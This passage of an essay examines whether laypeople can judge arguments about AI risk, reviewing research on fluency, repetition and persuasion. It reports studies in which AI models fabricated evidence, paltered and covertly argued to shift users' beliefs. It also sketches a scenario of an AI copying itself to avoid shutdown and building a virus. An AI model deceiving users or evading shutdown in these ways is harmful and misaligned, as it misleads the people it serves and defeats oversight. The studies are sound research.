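| Names the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out the supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 |
| Answers opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without answering them | 65 | −0.05 |

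The effects are small, but O'Keefe concludes that persuaders don't generally have to choose between arguing well and winning people over. This is mildly reassuring about audiences, but much less useful for telling true claims from false ones, because someone who is wrong can do everything in the first five rows. For example, Velikovsky's defenders answered their critics, and Alexander found the answers convincing.

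The last row is more worrying because it shows that admitting an objection you can't answer makes you slightly less persuasive than never mentioning it. AI risk is so unsettled that honest writers on either side will often have to make such admissions. Readers who therefore trust a more confident writer may end up favoring the weaker argument.

### The case that people are hard to fool

Some psychologists think better of lay judgement than these results suggest. Hahn and her colleague Mike Oaksford judge an argument by how much it ought to change a reasonable person's belief, which depends on the likelihood ratio. By this standard, many supposed fallacies are sometimes good arguments. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" has the same form as "this drug is safe, because trials have found no side effects". The drug argument can be strong if there have been many careful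 trials, since they would probably have revealed side effects if the drug were dangerous. The ghost argument is weak because nobody has run a search that would have settled whether ghosts exist.

Hahn and Oaksford found that ordinary people are sensitive to such differences, and rate the argument about the drug as stronger when it rests on fifty trials than when it rests on one. A participant who ignores a textbook's list of fallacies may therefore be reasoning well. But Hahn also says that intuition can be "hopelessly at sea", for example when people must decide whether a circular argument provides real support. Laypeople also don't need to know any pharmacology to judge the number of trials or the number of people in a study.

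Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason* that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with other people. On their account, people are lazy and biased when they come up with arguments for their own views, but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. A group can therefore do better than its members would alone, because each person checks what the others say.

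Some evidence that people can recognise a strong argument comes from a puzzle with four cards, which show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people working alone get it wrong, often by choosing E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. Groups that discuss the puzzle solve it far more often than individuals do, since one member who has worked out the answer can usually explain it to the others.

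In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier extends the argument to persuasion in general. He thinks people are hard to fool because they compare what they hear with what they already believe, look at the reasons offered, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. He argues that most propaganda, advertising and political campaigning changes few minds, and that people go wrong more often by rejecting true messages than by accepting false ones. If he is right, most people need Alexander's policy less than Alexander supposed, and a layperson is more likely to dismiss a sound warning about AI than to fall for an unsound one.

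The evidence from group discussion transfers poorly to AI risk. Once someone has explained the card puzzle, each member of the group can check the answer for herself in a few seconds. Nobody can check so quickly whether a future AI system will seek power, so a group member who is right about this has no similarly easy way to show the others.

People who resist a bad argument may not be good at judging arguments, since they might just dislike its conclusion and would then resist good arguments for it too. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* tested this with the kind of political argument that people meet on social media. Participants reported their beliefs about a set of claims and then rated good and bad arguments about them. Their beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. In a replication, Deans-Browne and colleagues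 (2024) again found that people preferred arguments they agreed with, but people also rated good arguments above both those that contradicted themselves and those that merely appealed to authority.

Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, also showed 840 British adults the same arguments about immigration. Participants rated an argument as stronger when they agreed with it. This need not be irrational, since someone with good reasons to think a conclusion false has some reason to suspect an argument for it, even before she finds the mistake. But it means people probably judge arguments better in the experiments with neutral claims than they would on contested topics. Few laypeople will approach an argument about human extinction as neutrally as one about computer games and the sense of direction.

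Montez and Harwood (2025), in *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*, ran an experiment on political arguments with 308 people. Those with more intellectual humility, meaning awareness that their own beliefs could be wrong, were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. This is a problem for adopting epistemic learned helplessness out of modesty, because the people most willing to doubt their own judgement may be the ones whose judgement is most worth using, at least on ordinary political questions.

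### Long and technical arguments

None of these experiments tested people on arguments much like the case for AI risk. The arguments were between a sentence and a few paragraphs long, covered subjects such as university exams, and had flaws that readers could spot using everyday knowledge. To assess even one of Carlsmith's premises, that it is hard to build AI systems that never seek power in unintended ways, a reader would need to know something about how companies train such systems.

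People probably do worse on such arguments. Lack of knowledge is one thing that stops people from taking the central route, and the students in Nijmegen apparently missed flaws that required no special knowledge. The Nijmegen researchers suspected that only highly motivated experts in argumentation would catch subtler ones. However, their participants read a short text once and then had about three minutes to write down their thoughts. Someone who is seriously worried about AI can spend weeks on the question, look up unfamiliar terms and search for replies to each argument. The existing experiments don't show whether the extra time would make up for the extra difficulty.

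Researchers could test this by choosing a technical field in which specialists know the answers and giving laypeople several days to study long arguments from it, half of them containing serious errors. This would be much harder with AI risk, because the experimenters would first have to agree on which arguments were sound.

Even that experiment might overstate the participants' ability, depending on where the errors came from. In most of this research, the experimenters create the weak argument by deliberately damaging it, and they do nothing to make up for the damage. People who defend a false theory in real life have every reason to fix the weaknesses in their argument. They can find a larger study or an expert with a more suitable title, and drop the examples that critics have refuted. By the time their argument reaches a layperson, the flaws she would have noticed may be gone, even though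 the theory is still false.

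## Why do some unsound arguments feel convincing?

Unsound arguments can feel convincing because people judge an argument partly by how easily they take it in and how well they think they understand it. A skilled writer can increase both without making the argument any sounder. Psychologists have found several ways this happens, but most of the effects are small, and a few well-known findings have not held up.

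### Repetition and easy reading

People tend to treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in a message, as a sign that the message is true. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to call the easily read statements true, although the colour of the text is no evidence of where Osorno is. Video may work the same way. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated a message's credibility at 6.2 out of 7 when the picture was clear and 5.8 when it was not. But 126 people thought someone had altered the unclear video, compared with 22 for the clear one, so suspicion may explain much of the difference.

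Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and people rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment in which Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate claims such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later, the participants rated a mixture of old and new claims and gave the old ones higher ratings, whether or not they were true.

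This result has held up well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing, the estimated standardised difference was 0.37 (95% CI 0.30 to 0.44). This means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time. In the experiments on argument quality, a better argument beat a worse one about 61% of the time. Hearing a claim twice seems to help it about as much as giving it better evidence, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of experiment.

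A favourable meta-analysis isn't conclusive by itself. In a classic experiment on ease of recall, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, supposedly because twelve were hard to find. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) points out that a thorough meta-analysis supported such effects, with an average effect size of about 0.4, yet a replication in a large national sample failed, as did the first preregistered one. The illusory truth effect has held up in a preregistered study. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) is a Registered Report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Its 567 participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with averages of 4.52 and 4.14, and the effect appeared at every interval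 tested, from a few minutes to a month.

Most research on how repetition affects belief used single statements about trivia, not arguments. But a reader who has often heard one premise of an argument may accept it without noticing that nobody has supported it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that the effect also occurs on contested scientific subjects.

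It helps to judge whether a claim is true when first encountering it. Ye and colleagues' average effect was 0.10 in studies that asked people to judge each statement's truth at first exposure, compared with 0.47 in studies where people just read or listened. This protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. A layperson reading about AI risk would probably gain more from questioning each premise as she reads it than from reminding herself that people are gullible.

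### Irrelevant science

People also find an explanation more satisfying when it includes scientific details, even if the details explain nothing. Psychologists call this effect seductive allure. Deena Weisberg and colleagues demonstrated it in 2008 with good and bad explanations of psychological findings. For example, people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which merely restates the finding. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans linking the mistake to circuits in the frontal lobe. Novices and neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they included such details, but neuroscience experts did not.

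Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment five times. Combining their results with the original, they found that neuroscience wording raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. They found little support for the popular claim that pictures of brains persuade people. Adding a picture to a news article raised agreement with it by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale, based on ten experiments with 1,971 people plus the original data.

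Later evidence on the wording is mixed but mostly favourable. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 430 people in which irrelevant neuroscience mainly impressed those with less expertise. The researchers ran that study because a classroom exercise, held over many years with 887 students, had produced a different result, with students rating the good explanation highest when it contained no neuroscience. However, the exercise used only one of the original eighteen findings, and its results varied a lot from year to year.

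Irrelevant scientific details can make an explanation more convincing even when they aren't about the brain. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor gave 259 people explanations from six sciences. Half of the participants read versions with an irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as a remark about testosterone in an explanation of why male lizards bob their heads at each other. These details raised ratings by 0.22 points on a scale from −3 to 3, although they did not help in social science. Good explanations were rated 1.23 points higher than bad ones, so people still judged mainly by quality. But the bad explanations were circular or gave no mechanism, and the flaws in an unsound argument about AI will rarely be so obvious.

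The claim that a chatbot "only multiplies matrices" is a detail of this kind. It is true, and it may make a reassuring argument feel deeper, but it doesn't show whether a system built from such operations could resist being shut down. Someone arguing that AI is dangerous can likewise mention gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to adjust a model during training, even though the argument doesn't depend on how the procedure works.

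### Overrating one's own understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimation was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

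Explaining probably doesn't cause all of the fall in ratings. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, repeated the experiment with a control group who copied out a description of a room. The control group's ratings also fell, by about half as much. Explaining did have an effect, but it was unexpectedly broad. People who tried to explain how a zipper works also lowered their ratings for other things, including how snow forms. In earlier work from the same laboratory, people who had tried and failed to explain something, even something irrelevant such as how a helicopter flies, moved their opinions on economic questions further towards those of economists than towards those of the public. Trying to explain an AI risk argument might therefore make a layperson more willing to defer to experts, as well as showing her which steps she doesn't understand.

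According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely cause of the illusion of understanding is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. People who use a chatbot every day know a lot about what it does. But whether an AI system will seek power depends on how training shapes it, and daily use reveals little about that. Readers could check their understanding by writing down, from memory, how training might produce or prevent a power-seeking system.

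Simple writing can add to the problem. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. The laypeople agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them, which the researchers call the easiness effect. In an earlier study, easier texts also made laypeople less inclined to want an expert's advice. Some of the extra confidence may be deserved, because people do understand plain writing better. But a popular article can be easy to follow because the writer left out the disputes and exceptions that make the question hard, and readers cannot see what is missing. The easiness effect has had fewer independent tests than illusory truth. Newcomers at a Harvard talk on AI risk showed a similar rise in confidence.

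Someone who has heard only one side of a dispute may feel no less informed than someone who has heard both. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested this on 1,261 Americans with a story about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

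| What people read | Recommended merging (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Arguments for merging only | 88% |
| Both sides | 55% |
| Arguments for staying separate only | 23% |

People who had read one side thought their information was as adequate as the control group did, and were more confident in their recommendations, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. This is understandable, because they had no way of knowing that anyone had withheld arguments. Readers outside the laboratory are often in the same position. A person who discovers AI risk through one book or one sceptical podcast may have no idea what the other side would say.

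The remedy worked well in this experiment. Half of the people in the one-sided groups then read the missing arguments, and their recommendations became similar overall to the control group's. But hardly anyone can have had strong feelings about this imaginary school, so a reader who has spent months on one side of the AI debate may find it much harder to change their mind. Reading both sides also doesn't always settle a person's mind, as Alexander found with Velikovsky.

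### Detailed scenarios

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In their 1983 paper on it, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. About 85% of the students in one test thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every bank teller active in the feminist movement is a bank teller.

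Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving people a reason for it.

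Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but they disagree about what it means. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case they are not making a mistake about probability. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors on a similar problem when they asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description. The objection about wording is weaker for the forecasters, because they gave numerical probabilities.

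A story about AI can exploit the same tendency. Suppose a layperson reads the following scenario:

1. A company lets an AI system run its data centres.
2. The system copies itself to outside servers so that nobody can shut it down.
3. It makes money through online fraud.
4. It pays several laboratories to make parts of a new virus, without telling any of them what the parts are for.
5. The virus kills everyone.

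Suppose also that she gives each step a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened, which is very generous, especially for the last step. The probability of all five is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%, but she may feel that the whole story is likely because each step seems likely. Adding that the outside servers are in Iceland would make the story more vivid but slightly less probable.

The probability of this story is only a lower bound on the probability of extinction from AI, because AI could cause extinction in many other ways. The calculation therefore doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. The forecasters' estimates were inconsistent, but logic alone can't show which group was wrong. The group asked only about the suspension may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of how it might happen. So a scenario can be a good reason to raise an estimate if it shows the reader a way the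 event could happen that she hadn't considered, but it misleads her if she treats its details as evidence.

Reassuring stories have the same structure. Early AI systems will misbehave in small ways, companies will notice, the public will demand rules, governments will agree on them, and engineers will fix the problem before anyone builds a dangerous system. If each step has a 70% chance, the whole story again has about a 17% chance, though things could also go well in other ways. A reader may find this story easier to accept than the one about the virus because it resembles how people have dealt with cars and medicines.

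The other mechanisms can favour reassurance too. People have heard many times that AI is just a tool, and repetition may add more to that claim's credibility than to that of the warnings. Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and many people see the claim that AI will kill everyone as extremely implausible. And someone who has only heard engineers describe their systems' clumsy mistakes may feel fully informed. A layperson therefore can't protect herself from fluent arguments just by favouring the less alarming conclusion.

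### How clarity ends inquiry

These effects matter more if they also stop people from checking. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that they can. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people must somehow decide when they have thought about a question enough. Nguyen suggests that they rely on a feeling of clarity, the sense that a subject fits together and is now easy to explain. This is usually sensible, since real understanding often produces the same feeling. But someone who wants to mislead people can design ideas to produce it, and people will then stop investigating before they find the mistake.

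Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories and the numerical measures that bureaucracies use. A conspiracy theory gives its believers a simple way to explain almost any event, so they have one apparent insight after another. A numerical score makes complicated things easy to compare and communicate, and people who rely on it may stop asking what it leaves out. A single figure for the probability of extinction from AI could have this effect, whether it is 0.1% or 50%.

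Nguyen's account would explain why Alexander was so reluctant to look for rebuttals to Velikovsky. Nguyen recommends being suspicious of an unusually strong and easy feeling of clarity, much as people learn to be wary of food engineered to be delicious. This is less drastic than epistemic learned helplessness, because the reader keeps investigating instead of deciding that her judgement is useless.

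The account is a philosophical argument, and some evidence suggests that the feeling of understanding doesn't always end curiosity. Gehlbach and colleagues asked participants who had read one article how curious they would be to read a second, and the average answer was 70 out of 100. Those who thought their information was more adequate were, if anything, slightly more curious (*r* = 0.14). But saying you're curious takes no effort, and someone convinced by a 400-page book may be less willing to read another 400 pages against it.

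### When ease is a good sign

Easy claims are often true, which is a good objection to treating fluency as merely a source of error. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that fluency and truth frequently go together in ordinary life, so people learn to treat one as a sign of the other. Many people repeat that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and few repeat any particular falsehood about the capital. A coherent argument is also easier to follow than an incoherent one, so the effort of reading a muddled argument can be a fair reason to doubt it.

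Like being convincing, being easy to take in is evidence for a claim only if true claims in the field have this quality more often than false ones. It isn't evidence if the people who promote false claims repeat and polish them as much as others do true ones.

Repetition is better evidence when the people repeating a claim have checked it independently. In the information cascade example, everyone after Carol repeated the same verdict without adding any evidence. The feeling that an argument is easy to follow is also more informative when it comes from the argument's logic rather than from good typography or having heard the conclusion before. People are bad at telling these sources apart because they notice the feeling of ease more than what caused it.

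Feedback can correct the habit of treating ease as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the illusory truth effect reversed after participants had come to associate ease with falsehood. Someone who reads many weather forecasts could learn this way whether the confident, well-written ones are accurate. Readers of AI risk arguments get almost no such feedback, because they can't find out which forecasts of extinction were right. The best-known writers on both sides have also had years to make their arguments easy to follow, so ease may reflect the writer's practice more than the argument's truth.

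### Text written by AI

Fluency is a weaker sign of truth when it takes little effort to produce. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that a person who speaks fluently about a complex subject usually knows something about it, since doing so is hard. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Maynard calls its fluency an "honest non-signal" because it is real but doesn't indicate the knowledge it would in a person. This is a hypothesis about why people might fail to scrutinise AI text, and he allows that readers may learn to discount its fluency, as they learned to discount advertising.

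Readers seem to find AI text easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI system, and found the AI text more readable about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. The speed at which text appears on the screen can also affect how readers judge it, even though the speed doesn't change what the text says. Participants in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) thought AI text was best when it appeared at 600 words per minute, the speed they found most comfortable.

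It is less clear how far this ease makes people believe falsehoods. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports that readers without guidance gave fluent AI falsehoods an average rating of 6.28 and accurate text 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that readers could identify the accurate text, though it doesn't prove that they never can.

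AI systems can also remove signs of doubt that would have helped a reader. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed scientific texts along a chain about a hundred times. People found the final versions more credible than the originals, even for a text that was carefully hedged at the start. The rewriting made hedged language more assertive, although the evidence had not changed. It had less effect on what people intended to do, so a text that sounds more authoritative may not influence decisions as much. A layperson who asks a chatbot to summarise the debate about AI risk could still get a clearer and more confident account than specialists would give her.

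Labeling a text as AI-written doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which such labels made people doubt news headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by humans.

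## Are people persuaded of false claims as easily as of true ones?

A skilled persuader can convince people of a false claim about as easily as a true one, at least if the persuader is free to invent evidence and nobody replies. True claims have an advantage when the persuader has to stick to accurate statements, or when listeners already know something about the subject.

Alexander's policy assumes that people are persuaded of false claims about as easily as of true ones. This is hard to test with human persuaders, because someone who has to defend a falsehood may argue half-heartedly. An AI system can argue either side of a question thousands of times with similar skill.

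### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Each person then discussed the theory by text with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their confidence again. In three of the experiments, the researchers also allowed the model to make up evidence. An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classified 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

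The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts was small enough to be chance. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

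Participants also thought more highly of the model when it was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for its arguments against. They also reported hearing more that was new to them and found the model more collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among those who had heard the case for the conspiracy. This is understandable because people had picked theories they half believed, so arguments against them went against their own leanings. Those arguments were also less likely to be new, since most people have already heard the official account of events like the moon landings.

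In the first experiment, very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. If this difference is real, a very large change of mind is evidence for the new belief, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. However, some of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the average participant started slightly above the middle.

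People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote imaginary social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model, even where it changed private beliefs just as much.

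### When the persuader has to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The proportion of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, but still fell by 11.0 when it argued against one. The instruction therefore reduced the model's persuasiveness much more when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately and call its results exploratory, but the difference is large.

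Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as the same model when allowed to lie.

The model did this mainly by choosing which true things to mention, which is called paltering. For example, NASA lost the original tapes of the first moon landing, and someone can say so without adding that other recordings survive. A listener who checked each statement would find nothing false. Even in the first two experiments, most of the model's claims for the conspiracy theories were accurate.

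The fourth experiment used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. The proportions of their claims that were false were 41%, 82% and 89%, so Claude was the most persuasive of the three with the smallest proportion of false claims. When instructed to raise belief, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a chatbot gives truth an advantage therefore depends a good deal on how the company has built it.

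### Facts persuade, whether or not they are true

Other experiments help explain why lying made so little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried, including stories and moral appeals. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions.

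About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but several things that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending whichever of 12 or more draft replies a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

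The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy doesn't always hold. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. This is a little better than people preferring falsehoods, but it doesn't help a listener who can't tell which claims are true.

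### AI against human experts

AI is more persuasive than people who argue for a living, apparently because it can produce facts more quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models and several kinds of human persuader could change people's minds about UK policies by text. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

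| Persuader | Change in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p.

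Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied was 0.05. Listeners also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones. The researchers offer three possible reasons why the number of claims matters: each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to a given listener, or listeners may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

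### Evidence does move people

Evidence can still change people's minds. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations. With an effect of that size, a random person who has had one of these conversations will, about 62% of the time, believe the theory less than a random person who hasn't.

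These results are encouraging, because many people assume that believers in conspiracy theories can't be persuaded by argument. But they are also what we would expect if people respond to apparent evidence without being able to check it. Someone who gives up a false belief because a chatbot lists ten facts against it may be reasoning in much the same way as someone who adopts one because a chatbot lists ten facts in its favour.

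We don't know whether false beliefs last as long as corrected ones. Costello, Pelrine and their team had to correct the false beliefs they had encouraged before participants left, so they couldn't measure two months later whether those beliefs had lasted.

### What listeners already know

People seem to be persuaded more easily of true claims than of false ones when they have some knowledge to compare an argument with. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question. Those who took it alone got 70% right. Accuracy was 82% on questions where Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and 55% where it argued for the wrong one.

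Accuracy fell more when persuaders argued for wrong answers than it rose when they argued for right ones, because people started with far more right answers than wrong ones. In effect, Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and reversed about 22% of the right ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects in a similar ratio. Being persuaded was therefore some evidence that the persuader was right, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 2. This calculation slightly overstates how well people distinguished true claims from false ones, because people who know an answer are harder to persuade than people who have guessed.

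The advantage disappeared in an experiment with harder questions. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, on which students did no better than chance. After four conversations with GPT-4.5 about other questions, each student discussed one of these that they had answered with little confidence. The model talked students out of wrong answers 76% of the time and out of right answers 82% of the time. With only 120 students in the comparison, the difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the model was more persuasive when it was right. Across their four experiments, the researchers found a truth advantage only when people had been very confident in their original answer.

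This fits Mercier's view that people check what they hear against what they already believe, and it fits Alexander's trouble with a subject he knew little about.

### When both sides argue

Most of these experiments showed people only one side of the case. A defender of open debate would say that truth wins when the other side can answer, because invented evidence then hurts the side that uses it.

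The corrections in the conspiracy experiments are some evidence for this. Everyone who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory read that it might have lied to them, then talked with another model that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. The fourth experiment suggests that people weren't just agreeing with whoever spoke last. People who had heard the case against a theory also had a second conversation correcting that model's false claims, and their disbelief in the theory stayed mostly intact.

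The corrections had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers had announced that the first model might have deceived people, and nobody defended the conspiracy theory against the corrections the way Velikovsky's supporters defended his theory.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI models debating each other were more persuasive when defending the position they had originally favoured. The paper presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But arguments for the position a model had not favoured were rated higher in quality. The questions were also subjective, so the debates can't show whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones. A better test would give two equally skilled debaters a technical question with a known answer, let both reply until they had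 nothing left to say, and ask laypeople to judge.

### Long conversations and passing mentions

People have to spend time on an argument before it can persuade them, whether or not it is true. Velez and colleagues tested this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

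The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert effect was just detectable, but about a tenth the size of the open one. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, and those who did saw only a sentence or two at a time. The covert group still noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

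This suggests that laypeople are unlikely to pick up a view about AI risk from stray remarks, but that they could be persuaded of a false one by studying the case for it. Someone who follows celandine13's advice and works through the arguments is in much the same position as the people who had the open conversation.

### AI risk arguments

The evidence on the number of claims probably applies to AI risk too. A long article or chatbot answer can list dozens of facts about benchmarks, experiments and company policies, and a reader may be impressed by the number of facts without knowing whether any of them matters. She could partly protect herself by identifying the two or three claims the conclusion depends on and examining only those.

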